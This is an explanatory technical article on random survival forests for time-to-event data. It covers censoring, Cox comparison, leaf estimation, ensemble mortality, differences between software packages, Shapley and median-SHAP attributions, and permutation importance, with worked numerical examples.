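# Explaining random survival forests: feature attribution for tree-ensemble models of time-to-event outcomes

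## What a random survival forest predicts, and why it is hard to read

A random survival forest predicts how long it will take until an event happens, such as the death of a patient or the failure of a machine. The study of such waiting times is called survival analysis. The model consists of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions about people's features, such as age, blood values and treatment received, to sort them into groups, and bases its prediction for a person on the group they end up in. The forest averages the trees' predictions. *Random Survival Forests* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, 2008) adapted the method from the random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman had devised for classification and regression. Medical researchers use it widely. Of the 196 studies in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, 114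 reported results from a random survival forest or another tree-based method.

A random survival forest predicts a curve over time for each person, but it does not show which features shaped that curve. Feature attribution tries to identify them. An attribution is a number, or a curve over time, that measures how much one feature contributed to a prediction or to the model's accuracy. Judging an attribution requires knowing what the forest computes, starting with the data it learns from.

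### Censoring, survival and hazard

Survival data are incomplete because some participants are still alive when a trial ends and others drop out. Researchers know only that the event had not happened to these people by a certain time, which statisticians call censoring. The data therefore record for each person an observed time, which is the time of the event or of the censoring, whichever came first, and an indicator that equals 1 for an event and 0 for censoring. Deleting the censored people would bias the analysis toward short survival, since a patient who was alive at last contact after nine years is evidence of long survival.

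Most methods assume that the reasons for censoring are unrelated to a person's risk, but this isn't always true. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) cite research in which marginalized groups had more censoring, which can make a model overestimate survival.

Three functions describe the time to an event. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the event rate at time t among those who have not yet had the event. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from time 0 to t. For a single distribution, S(t) = exp(−H(t)). With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, for example, H(5) is 0.5 and the chance of surviving five years is exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. H(t) can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

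### The Cox model as the readable alternative

For fifty years the standard way to relate features to survival has been the model that David Cox published in 1972. It gives a person with features x₁ to x_p the hazard

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_p x_p).

Under the proportional hazards assumption, everyone shares the baseline hazard h₀(t), and a person's features multiply it by a factor that does not change over time. For each death, the fitting procedure divides the modeled hazard of the person who died by the summed hazards of everyone still at risk, so the baseline cancels out. The product of these fractions is the partial likelihood, and the fitted coefficients b maximize it.

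An analyst can read a Cox model from its coefficients. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* (Graf, Todd and Baksh, 2026) fits one to data from a trial of a synthetic estrogen in 474 men with advanced prostate cancer. A history of cardiovascular disease has a coefficient of 0.467. Since exp(0.467) is about 1.60, the predicted death rate for men with that history is about 60 percent higher than for otherwise identical men, and this ratio is the same in the first month as in the fifth year. Interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, are also easy to read. Bone metastases have a coefficient of 0.63, and their interaction with treatment has a coefficient of −0.612, so metastases raise the log-hazard by 0.63 in men on placebo or the lowest dose but by only 0.018 in men on the higher doses.

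A Cox model includes a curved effect or an interaction only if the analyst specifies it in advance, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per feature. The proportional hazards assumption also fails quite often. A standard test rejected it in both of the clinical trials that Graf and colleagues analyzed. Langbein and colleagues note that methodologists have questioned the interpretation of the hazard ratio even when all the model's assumptions hold.

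### Growing the forest

A random survival forest does not use the formula. The algorithm first draws bootstrap samples, which are random samples of people taken with replacement from the original data, and grows one tree on each. Each sample leaves out about 37 percent of the people, and these "out-of-bag" people later serve as test cases for that tree. Ishwaran and colleagues grew 1,000 trees in their experiments.

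A tree starts with its whole sample in one node and splits it in two, for example into people aged up to 62 and people over 62. At every node, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features for the split. This makes the trees differ, which matters because averaging cancels only the errors they don't share.

To choose among candidate splits, the forest usually applies the log-rank statistic, which compares the survival of two groups. Suppose that at some time 100 people in the node are still at risk (alive and under observation), 40 of them would go to the left side of the split, and 5 of the 100 die. If the split were unrelated to survival, the expected number of deaths on the left would be 5 × 40/100 = 2. If 4 occur there, the excess is 2. The statistic adds up these excesses over all death times in the node and divides the total by the standard deviation it would have if the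 split were unrelated to survival. If this were the only death time, the standard deviation would be about 1.07 and the score about 1.86. The tree keeps the feature and threshold with the largest absolute score.

The log-rank rule is slow because it sums over every death time for every threshold. *Efficient Log-Rank Updates for Random Survival Forests* (Sverdrup, Yang and LeBlanc, 2025) found that three leading software packages all compute it this way. The paper's approximation cut the running time to about a third on 100,000 simulated people followed for 260 months. The rule also adds positive and negative excesses together, so they can cancel. A treatment that prevents deaths early and causes them late can therefore score close to zero, and the tree may not split on it. Graf and colleagues found that other splitting rules sometimes did better than the log-rank rule when hazards were not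 proportional.

The 2008 algorithm keeps splitting until another split would leave a final group, or leaf, with fewer than a minimum number of distinct deaths. Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in an overview also titled *Random Survival Forests*, state the limit as a minimum number of people. Under either rule, the trees grow deep. A deep tree follows the data so closely that its predictions are erratic, and the forest relies on averaging across trees to remove most of that variation.

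### One leaf by hand

Inside a leaf the tree treats everybody alike and estimates a single cumulative hazard for the group with the Nelson–Aalen estimator. At each death time this estimator adds the number of deaths divided by the number of people still at risk. Take a leaf with five patients:

| Time | What happened | At risk | Added to H | H(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | death | 5 | 1/5 | 0.20 |
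| 3 | censored | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | death | 3 | 1/3 | 0.53 |
| 8 | death | 2 | 1/2 | 1.03 |
| 9 | censored | 1 | 0 | 1.03 |

The patient censored at time 3 adds no step but still affects the result. She is one of the five at risk at time 2 but is no longer at risk at time 5, so the step there is 1/3 instead of 1/4. With so few patients, the estimate is rough. H(8) = 1.03 implies a survival probability of exp(−1.03), or 36 percent, while the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies the fraction of at-risk patients who survive each death time, gives 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 27 percent.

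The values of H at the five observed times, 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.53 + 1.03 + 1.03, sum to 3 before rounding, which is the number of deaths in the leaf. Ishwaran and colleagues call this property conservation of events. It holds in every leaf because each death contributes a total of 1 to the sum. A death with five people at risk adds 1/5 to the cumulative hazard at each of those five people's observed times. Likewise, the death at time 5 adds 1/3 for each of three people, and the death at time 8 adds 1/2 for each of two. Since the cumulative hazard can be summed into a count of deaths, Ishwaran and colleagues also used it to define ensemble mortality, a single risk number per person.

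For a new patient, each tree answers its questions from the top down until the patient lands in one leaf, and it returns that leaf's cumulative hazard. The forest's prediction is the average over the B trees:

H(t | x) = (1/B) · [H₁(t | x) + … + H_B(t | x)].

For someone in the training data, the prediction can be averaged over just the trees whose bootstrap samples left that person out. Comparing these out-of-bag predictions with the observed outcomes estimates the forest's error without a separate test set.

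Gradient-boosted survival trees, the other common tree ensemble, are grown in sequence, with each tree correcting what the sum of the earlier trees still gets wrong. *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) describes this as gradient descent on an objective such as the Cox partial likelihood. In the usual Cox form, the sum of the trees f₁ to f_M replaces the weighted sum in Cox's formula, so that h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(f₁(x) + … + f_M(x)). The trees add up on the log-hazard scale, whereas a random survival forest averages cumulative hazards. The boosted model can represent curved effects and interactions, but it keeps proportional hazards and outputs one number per person. Turning that number into a survival curve requires a separate estimate of the baseline, commonly Breslow's, which is a Nelson–Aalen estimate that weights each person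 at risk by exp(f₁(x) + … + f_M(x)). Boosted trees can also use other objectives. The comparison in *SurvICL* (2026), a paper on a pretrained survival model, includes boosted trees that directly optimize how well the model ranks people by risk.

### Why the forest is hard to read

A random survival forest predicts a survival curve for each patient. Ishwaran and Lu fitted one to 2,231 patients with heart failure, 742 of whom died, using 39 features. They then plotted the predicted survival curves of two hypothetical patients who had median values on every feature except peak oxygen uptake, which was 12.8 in one and 19.3 in the other. The gap between the curves differs between one year and five years, so there is no single answer to how much oxygen uptake contributed until someone chooses a time or a way of summarizing the curve.

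The forest's size also makes it hard to read. One small survival tree is easy to follow, and clinicians have used such trees to define risk groups. But if each leaf in the heart-failure example held about 15 people, a tree would have roughly 150 leaves and a forest of 1,000 trees about 150,000. No one could draw their average as a single tree. One tree might split on oxygen uptake at 14 near the top, while another splits on it at 17 far down, and only for patients with poor kidney function. No coefficient summarizes these splits. Ishwaran and colleagues present the forest's automatic handling of nonlinear effects and interactions as an advantage, and for prediction it is. But nobody has written the interactions down, so anyone who wants to know about them has to look for them after the forest is fitted.

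Effects in a forest can also change over time, which a Cox coefficient cannot express. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients, followed for up to five years, with a treatment that at first protects and later harms, as an effective but highly invasive therapy might. They fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest and plotted each model's predictions for individual patients with and without treatment. Only the forest reproduced the reversal. The Cox model was easier to read but misleading, and an explanation that summarized the forest's treatment effect in one number would have hidden the reversal too.

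Finally, researchers cannot check an individual's predicted survival curve against the true one. A study records when a patient died or left, but not the patient's probability of surviving to each time. An ordinary regression model predicts a quantity that researchers can later measure for the same person, but here they can only compare predictions with outcomes across a group. If a method attributes a drop of eight percentage points in a man's five-year survival probability to smoking, there is no observed figure to compare it with. Researchers in this field rely heavily on simulations because they choose the true curve themselves and therefore know it.

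These difficulties have practical consequences in medicine. Langbein and colleagues mention that a model can conceal biases, and that European data protection law requires transparency when software processes patients' data.

### What the loss of readability buys

Whether a forest is worth this trouble depends on how much better it predicts, and comparisons mainly use two measures. The concordance index (C-index) measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score takes the squared difference between a person's predicted survival probability at a given time and their actual status then (1 for alive, 0 for dead), with weights that correct for censoring. The integrated Brier score averages this over time.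 Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25.

The early evidence favored forests. The 2008 paper compared methods on eleven datasets by the C-index, and forests with log-rank splitting had the lowest error in nearly all cases. When Ishwaran and colleagues added 10, 50 and 100 columns of random noise to a breast cancer dataset, the Cox model got steadily worse while the forests held up. The cancer review found reports of better prediction from machine learning in every cancer type except cervical cancer, but those reports are hard to rely on because the studies did not consistently compare the new methods with conventional ones.

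Benchmarks by researchers who are not promoting a new method of their own show less promising results. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, tuned and tested 19 models on 34 datasets, all with fewer features than people and at least 100 events. No method significantly beat the Cox model on either measure. On the integrated Brier score, only a boosted Cox model and a forest variant that splits on combinations of features ranked above it, and the standard forests ranked slightly below. Comparing average ranks over 34 datasets will miss small advantages, so the result does not prove that the methods perform equally, but it does make a large general advantage over the Cox model unlikely.

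Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, think Cox models have seemed sufficient because earlier tests were narrow. Their 49 datasets include some with far more features than people and some with up to 100,000 people, and they tuned each method in three different ways. On large datasets, boosted trees and two neural networks consistently beat the linear Cox models. They judged the random survival forest to have the best trade-off between ranking, calibration (the agreement of predicted with observed probabilities) and robustness, but some of its runs exceeded their 15-hour limit, and it scales poorly to very large samples. They still recommend a regularized Cox model, which shrinks its coefficients to prevent overfitting, as the default for small and medium datasets. The choice of method affected ranking less than the choice of dataset did. Differences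 between datasets explained 67 percent of the variation in the C-index, while the method, the tuning and the measured properties of the data together explained 23 percent.

Two studies from 2026 compare the models on clinical trials. Graf and colleagues used the prostate cancer trial and a trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. In *Random Survival Forest Versus Elastic-Net Regularized Cox Regression for Survival Prediction*, Brady, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used data from a British leukemia trial, with 3,057 patients left after cleaning. They trained a separate model of each type for each successive stage of treatment, using only the information available by then.

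| Trial | Measure | Cox | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease (Graf and colleagues) | C-index | 0.776 | 0.855 |
| | Integrated Brier score | 0.131 | 0.117 |
| Prostate cancer (Graf and colleagues) | C-index | 0.521 | 0.660 |
| | Integrated Brier score | 0.201 | 0.173 |
| Leukemia, end of induction (Brady and colleagues) | C-index | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Leukemia, stage 1 | C-index | 0.68 | 0.69 |
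| Leukemia, stage 2 | C-index | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Leukemia, stage 3 | C-index | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The forest performs best in every row, but the first four rows need caution. In the prostate trial, the confidence interval for the forest's C-index runs from 0.438 to 0.881, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. In the liver trial, only one of six splitting rules, and not the standard one, produced an interval that didn't overlap the Cox model's. The estimates also combine performance on held-out patients with performance on the patients used for fitting. Deep trees fit the latter very closely, so the combined estimates may overstate the forest's performance.

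Graf and colleagues compared the forest with a Cox model in simulations modeled on the same two trials, with 100 to 400 patients. The forest had the better integrated Brier score when the treatment worked differently in different patients and hazards were not proportional. When hazards were not proportional but there were no such interactions, the Cox model had a clearly better score, even though its proportional-hazards assumption was violated. The forest was also often less well calibrated, though the calibration method relies on Cox regression and may bias the comparison. Heavy censoring hurt the forest's ranking of patients more than the Cox model's.

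Burk and colleagues advise starting with the simple model and then asking whether a complex one justifies the extra computation and the loss of interpretability. The leukemia trial shows that the answer can change within one group of patients. At the end of induction, the forest's C-index is only 0.01 higher than the Cox model's, so a doctor who wants reasons along with a prediction loses almost nothing by using the Cox model. By stage 3, as records of treatment response accumulate, the gain is 0.06, and it becomes worth the effort to find out which patterns the forest captures that the Cox model does not.

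## Choosing which output of the forest to explain

Before attributing a forest's prediction to features, an analyst must decide which output to explain. The forest gives every patient a cumulative hazard curve and a survival curve, and analysts often reduce these curves to a single number. Five outputs are the usual candidates:

| Output | Question | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard curve H(t) | How much risk has built up by each time? | Accumulated hazard, with no upper limit | When a risk arose, since early risk stays in the total |
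| Survival curve S(t) | How likely is the patient to be event-free at each time? | Probability | Differences in risk when survival is already close to zero |
| Survival at one time, such as S(5 years) | How likely is the patient to reach that time? | Probability | Everything before and after that time |
| Ensemble mortality | How high is the patient's risk overall? | Expected number of events in the study | Timing |
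| Median survival time | When does the chance of survival fall to 50 percent? | Time | The rest of the curve |

A feature's effect can look different on the cumulative hazard and survival curves. Suppose smoking adds 0.1 to a patient's cumulative hazard. If the total rises from 0.05 to 0.15, survival falls from 95.1 to 86.1 percent, or nine percentage points. If it rises from 3.0 to 3.1, survival falls from 5.0 to 4.5 percent, or half a percentage point. Effects that add up on one scale can also look like interactions on another.

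A weakness of the cumulative hazard H(t) is that its value at five years still includes risk the patient faced only in the first month. The hazard h(t) would show when the risk occurred, but a forest's H jumps at each death time and is flat in between, so its slope is not a usable estimate of h(t). Ishwaran and Kogalur's *Random Hazard Forests* offers software that estimates the hazard directly.

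The forest's prediction at a single fixed time is the easiest output to explain to a patient, but the choice of time needs a reason. When plotting survival probability, randomForestSRC, the R package maintained by the method's inventors, uses the median follow-up time by default. That time depends on how long the study ran and may have no clinical meaning. *Survival Meets Classification* (2026) goes further and explains yes-or-no predictions derived from a survival model, which don't distinguish a patient just over the threshold from one far over it.

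When patients can have one of several events, such as relapse or death without relapse, *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) explains the cumulative incidence, the probability that an event of one particular type has happened by time t. Each feature gets a separate curve for each type of event. A single survival curve would hide the effect of a feature that raises the risk of one event and lowers the risk of another.

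### Ensemble mortality

Ensemble mortality adds up a patient's cumulative hazard over the observed times of all n people in the training data:

M(x) = H(T₁ | x) + H(T₂ | x) + … + H(T_n | x).

The times T₁ to T_n include censoring times as well as death times, and a time that two people share counts twice. Ishwaran and colleagues use this sum to extend conservation of events from a single leaf to the whole study, as if everyone in it resembled the patient. *Fast Unified Random Forests for Survival, Regression, and Classification (RF-SRC)*, the manual for randomForestSRC (Ishwaran and Kogalur, 2026), gives the example of a patient whose mortality is 100. If everyone had that patient's features, the expected number of events would be 100.

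This count is approximate for high-risk patients. The formula uses the follow-up times of the actual participants, although a group made up entirely of high-risk patients would have died sooner. If a patient's H is at least 2 at the times when 60 of 100 participants leave the study, those 60 alone contribute at least 120 expected deaths, which is more than there are participants. Mortality also grows with the size of the study, so a value of 100 indicates higher risk in a study of 150 people than in one of 2,000 with similar follow-up.

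The Python package scikit-survival computes a different sum. The reference page for *sksurv.ensemble.RandomSurvivalForest* describes the risk score as the total number of events, but the score is the sum of H over the distinct event times only. For the leaf of five patients with deaths at times 2, 5 and 8, ensemble mortality is 3, the number of deaths. The sum over the three death times is 0.20 + 0.53 + 1.03, or about 1.77, which does not correspond to any count. The two sums agree only if nobody is censored and no two deaths coincide.

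The risk score and ensemble mortality can rank patients differently. For example, a study might have one death at each of years 1, 2 and 3 and ten people censored at year 5. Patient A's cumulative hazard is 0.6 from year 1 on. Patient B's is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at the three death times and stays at 0.8. The risk score, summed over the death times, is 1.8 for A and 1.4 for B. Ensemble mortality, summed over all thirteen observed times, is 7.8 for A and 9.4 for B. An attribution of the risk score would therefore explain why A is at higher risk, while an attribution of ensemble mortality would explain why B is.

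The sources on randomForestSRC define its mortality differently. The manual describes an expected count of events, but the 2018 overview by Ishwaran and Lu writes mortality as a sum over the unique event times. The 2008 paper also uses this shorter sum to rank patients when it estimates the forest's error. In *Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods for Prediction and Variable Selection*, a set of course notes, Ishwaran and Lu fit a forest to 276 patients with liver disease who had 127 distinct event times, so the shorter sum would drop more than half of the terms.

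For people in the training data, an analyst also has to choose between explaining the output of all trees and explaining that of the out-of-bag trees alone. In the same notes, one patient has a mortality of 17.1 when all trees contribute and 28.1 when only the out-of-bag trees do. The first figure comes partly from trees trained on this patient's outcome, so an explanation of it partly reflects the forest's memorization of that outcome.

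Whichever sum the software uses, the resulting risk score does not show how risk varies over time. In scikit-survival's *Using Random Survival Forests*, a tutorial on 686 women with breast cancer, a 65-year-old with 26 affected lymph nodes has a risk score of 173.7 and an 80-year-old with 30 has 173.0. Three younger women with one affected node each have scores between 73.8 and 101.4. Only the plotted survival curves show that predictions for the six women in the example differ most in roughly the first 750 days.

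### Two ways to average the trees

A forest's survival curve depends on whether the forest averages its trees' survival probabilities or their cumulative hazards, H. Suppose that at time t a patient's leaf has H = 0.1 in one tree and H = 2.0 in another. The survival probabilities are exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and exp(−2.0) = 0.135, which average 0.52. Averaging the cumulative hazards instead gives H = 1.05, and a survival probability of exp(−1.05) = 0.35.

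Averaging the trees' survival probabilities gives a figure at least as high as averaging their cumulative hazards H and then converting the average to a survival probability, because exp(−H) is a convex function. The two figures are equal when all trees agree on H. Otherwise, the gap is roughly half the variance of the trees' H values, multiplied by exp(−H) at the average H.

The three main packages do not take the same route:

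| Package | Survival curve | Single risk number |
|---|---|---|
| ranger (R) | exp(−H), after averaging H over the trees | None in its standard predictions |
| randomForestSRC (R) | Average of the trees' Kaplan–Meier curves | Mortality |
| scikit-survival (Python) | Average of the trees' Kaplan–Meier curves | Sum of H over distinct event times |

All three average the trees' Nelson–Aalen curves to get H. The documentation of treeshap, an attribution package from the developer group ModelOriented, describes how ranger does this. The ranger manual, *A Fast Implementation of Random Forests* (Wright, 2026), adds that users can request each tree's prediction separately, so they can check the calculation themselves.

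Within a leaf, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is never higher than exp(−H). In the five-patient leaf, the two values were 27 and 36 percent. Averaging survival probabilities raises the forest's estimate, but using Kaplan–Meier estimates lowers it, so randomForestSRC and scikit-survival can predict higher or lower survival than ranger on identical trees.

So S(t) = exp(−H(t)) holds for a ranger forest but generally not for the curves from the other two packages. *Random Forest Survival Analysis with ggRandomForests* (Ehrlinger, 2026), a guide to plotting such forests, nevertheless defines the forest's cumulative hazard as −log S(t). In the two-tree example, −log 0.52 is 0.65, but the averaged cumulative hazard is 1.05. An analyst who computes attributions for one curve and converts them to the other would therefore be explaining a prediction that the forest did not make.

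Attribution software can introduce the same mismatch. To explain survival probabilities from a ranger forest, treeshap converts the hazard in each leaf into a survival probability and then averages over trees. ModelOriented warns that these explanations are "only proxies", since ranger averages the hazards before converting. In the two-tree example, treeshap would divide a survival probability of 0.52 among the features, although the forest predicts 0.35. The cumulative hazard and sums of it avoid this problem because they are plain averages over trees. Methods that compute exact attributions from the trees also rely on this averaging.

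Attribution packages also have different defaults. For a ranger survival forest, kernelshap (2025) explains H at each death time unless the user asks for probabilities, whereas treeshap explains the sum of H. Two analysts who accept the defaults would therefore get results in different units from the same forest. The time points can also depend on the software version. According to scikit-survival's *Release Notes* (2023), the package's curves have included all unique times in the training data since version 0.21, rather than only event times. Averaging an attribution over those time points now gives weight to censoring times as well.

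### Median survival time and median-SHAP

A median survival time is easy to understand, but it doesn't exist if the predicted survival curve never falls to 50 percent, which can happen when fewer than half of similar patients had the event during the study. The restricted mean survival time always exists. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen time, or the average number of years lived within, say, the first five. Langbein and colleagues estimate it by adding up survival probabilities over the observed times. The sum is in years only if each probability is first multiplied by the gap to the next time.

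Predicted survival times cause another problem for attributions based on Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all orders in which features can be revealed. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference, normally the average prediction. Survival times are usually skewed, and a few very long ones pull the average up. If five patients have predicted times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30 years, the mean is 8 and the median is 3. The patient with 4 years is predicted to outlive three of the other four, yet the attributions must add up to −4, so this patient's features look harmful on balance.

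*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2024) proposes median-SHAP, which uses medians in place of means. For each set of known features, the method fills in the unknown ones many times from a reference population and takes the median of the resulting predictions. A feature's contribution is the change in this median when the feature becomes known, averaged over all the sets with the usual Shapley weights. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the median prediction, which is +1 year for the patient predicted to survive 4 years.

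The paper presents this reference as a real person, the patient with the median prediction, whom a doctor can describe. In data on 500 heart attack patients, this is a 59-year-old with heart failure and a heart rate of 117. But the method uses only this person's predicted time. It does not compare their heart rate with that of the patient being explained, and patients with quite different features could share the median prediction. An analyst also cannot compute median-SHAP for each tree and average the results, as they could with means, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

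To test the method, Ter-Minassian and colleagues trained a forest to predict survival times and labeled each person by whether the prediction was above the median. They trained a classifier to predict these labels and explained it with ordinary Shapley values. If median-SHAP describes how a patient compares with the median patient, its attributions for the forest should resemble those for the classifier. The table gives the mean difference from the classifier's attributions, after scaling, where zero is a perfect match. The breast cancer features are the activity levels of four genes, measured in 198 patients.

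| Data | Feature | Ordinary Shapley values | Median-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Age | 7.84 | 1.87 |
| | Body mass index | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| | Heart failure | −0.54 | −1.03 |
| | Heart rate | 6.51 | 1.22 |
| Breast cancer | X202240 | 0.04 | 0.001 or less |
| | X219724_s | −3.32 | −1.41 |
| | X214806 | −2.54 | −3.57 |
| | X203306_s | 10.51 | −1.28 |

Median-SHAP was closer for three of the four features in each dataset and further off for the fourth. The test's design favors median-SHAP because the classifier separates people at the median. Positive and negative differences between patients can also cancel in these averages. The result supports using median-SHAP to explain whether someone is above or below the median, but it does not show that the attributions match the features' true effects.

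### One patient, two top features

The time an analyst chooses can decide which feature comes out on top. Suppose a patient who smokes has just had a risky operation. In the forest's predictions, the operation adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard during the first month and nothing afterwards, while smoking adds 0.04 every year. The effects simply add up, so there is no dispute about how to divide them. Compared with a non-smoker who had no operation, the contributions to H are:

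| Time | Operation | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 years | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The operation is the top feature at six months, and smoking is the top feature at five years. With ensemble mortality, the ranking depends on the length of follow-up, even if the patient and both effects are the same. If everyone stays in the study for at least a month, the operation contributes 0.10 per participant and smoking contributes 0.04 times the average observed time in years. Smoking therefore ranks first only if the average observed time exceeds 2.5 years.

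A sum over time is even less informative when a feature's effect changes direction. The treatment in the simulation by Langbein and colleagues could have a mortality attribution near zero despite strong effects in both phases, because its early benefit and later harm partly cancel.

### Criteria for choosing

If a decision has a natural time horizon, such as whether a patient is likely to live long enough to benefit from an operation, survival at that time is the best output to explain, provided enough people are still under observation then to give a reliable estimate. If nobody knows when a feature acts, or if its effect might reverse, the analyst should explain the whole curve, or at least its values at several times chosen before seeing the results. H is better for comparing the size of effects at different times, and S for telling patients what the effects mean for them.

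Ensemble mortality suits questions about ranking, such as who should get a follow-up visit first. It also matches the C-index, which measures how well the forest ranks people. Median survival time is useful only if most of the predicted curves fall to 50 percent, and the restricted mean is a safer choice in studies with few events.

The output should also be one that the software predicts. Most Shapley methods allow a direct check, because the attributions plus the average prediction should equal the package's prediction for the patient. A complete result might read, "Age lowered this patient's predicted five-year survival by eight percentage points, compared with the average prediction for the training patients, in a ranger forest." Another analyst could not reproduce the figure without the time, the scale and the reference.

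## Ranking features across the whole forest

A ranking for the whole forest orders features by how much its accuracy across everyone in the data depends on each one, rather than by their effect on one patient's prediction. The standard measure is permutation importance (VIMP), the rise in prediction error when one feature's information is scrambled. The result depends on the error measure, and the original method uses the concordance index.

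### How the concordance index counts pairs

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people that the forest ranks correctly. In the 2008 paper, Ishwaran and colleagues drop the pairs that don't reveal who died first. If the person with the shorter observed time left the study alive, for example, that person may have outlived the other. A tied prediction counts as half correct. (Pairs with identical observed times have their own scoring rules.)

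Suppose that a forest gives the following risk scores, which are out-of-bag cumulative hazards summed over the distinct event times, to five patients with the same outcomes as the five in the leaf described earlier:

| Observed time | Outcome | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | death | 2.5 |
| 3 | censored | 1.0 |
| 5 | death | 1.8 |
| 8 | death | 2.0 |
| 9 | censored | 0.5 |

Five patients make ten pairs. Three are unusable because the patient censored at time 3 has the shorter time. The forest ranks six of the other seven correctly, but it wrongly gives the patient who died at time 8 a higher score than the one who died at time 5. The C-index is 6/7, or 0.857, and the prediction error is 1 − 0.857 = 0.143.

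### Scrambling one feature

To find the importance of age, the 2008 method sends each tree's out-of-bag cases down that tree again. Wherever a node splits on age, the case goes to one of the two daughter nodes at random, while all other splits work as usual. The method then averages the resulting cumulative hazards over the trees and computes the error again. The importance of age is the new error minus the original error. A value of 0.04 means that the forest misranks four more of every 100 usable pairs when its splits on age are random.

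Breiman's earlier version shuffles the ages among the out-of-bag cases without changing the splits. Both versions break the link between a person's age and their path through the tree, and neither changes the predictions of a tree that never splits on age.

A useless feature can have negative importance if the random paths happen to predict slightly better. *ggRandomForests* (2016), a tutorial on plotting forests, advises ignoring features with negative or near-zero values. Scales also vary between reports. According to RDocumentation, randomForestSRC's confidence interval function multiplies survival importance by 100, so 0.04 appears as 4.

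### Why this is not the loss from refitting

Ishwaran and colleagues measure a feature's importance by removing it from a forest that has already learned to rely on it. They warn against reading an importance of 0.04 as the accuracy the forest would lose if the analyst had never collected the feature, because a forest grown without it could learn to use other features instead. If two features are highly correlated and both predict survival, each can have a large importance, yet removing one and regrowing the forest may leave the error unchanged.

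This mistake still appears in published papers. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) Outperforms Quick Sepsis-Related Organ Failure (qSOFA) Score*, a study of sepsis detection that used an ordinary classification forest, states that if a model scores 0.80 and a variable has an importance of 0.09, a model without that variable would score 0.71. *Variable selection in social-environmental data* describes the importance calculation as permuting each variable and refitting the forest.

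Langbein and colleagues describe a general method, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which trains a second model without a feature and compares the two models' errors. In randomForestSRC, holdout importance does something similar with small blocks of trees grown with and without the feature on the same bootstrap samples. Ishwaran and Kogalur recommend 1,000 trees per feature for holdout importance, so the heart failure data, with 39 features, would need 39,000 trees.

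*Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) defines importance without reference to any particular forest. Its exclusion importance is the drop in the best achievable accuracy when the feature is left out. This measure describes the data and can help decide, for example, whether a blood test is worth collecting, while permutation importance describes a fitted model. According to the paper, the two should give qualitatively similar results in some cases when features are independent.

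### The breast cancer noise test

To test whether importance separates real predictors from noise, Ishwaran and colleagues returned to the breast cancer data to which they had added 10, 50 and 100 columns of noise. The original data had eight features for women whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. For each version, they grew a forest of 1,000 trees, computed the importance of every feature, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average importance of each feature.

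| Feature | No added noise | 10 noise features | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive lymph nodes | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Progesterone receptor | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Estrogen receptor | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Hormone therapy | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Tumor grade | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tumor size | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
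| Menopause | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Noise (average absolute value) | — | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The number of positive nodes, age and the progesterone receptor all score far above the noise features in every version. With 100 noise features, an average of only 0.21 of them exceeded 0.002 per run. The paper therefore suggests 0.002 as a threshold above which a feature is unlikely to be noise.

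The threshold works well for the top three features and poorly for the rest. Hormone therapy's score falls from 0.005 to 0.001, although only the number of noise features changes. The paper describes the estrogen receptor as moderately predictive and tumor grade as unlikely to be predictive, but both score 0.003 in the original data. With 10 noise features, the average size of the noise equals the threshold.

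A low value is also only weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to survival. Langbein and colleagues fitted a forest to data from a German breast cancer trial, apparently the same data, but measured error with the Brier score. Tumor grade was among the five features their forest relied on most.

The figure of 0.002 also comes from one dataset, and chance differences in the C-index are larger in small studies. An analyst can set a threshold for each dataset by adding artificial noise features and seeing how large their importance gets. Langbein and colleagues describe another approach, PIMP, which shuffles outcomes among patients so that no feature has a real relation to survival. The importances that still arise give the range expected from chance.

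### Confidence intervals

Importance also varies with the sample of patients and with the random steps in the calculation. Ishwaran and Kogalur note that it can differ between runs of randomForestSRC even with the same random seed. Growing more trees reduces the variation from the random steps but not from the sample of patients.

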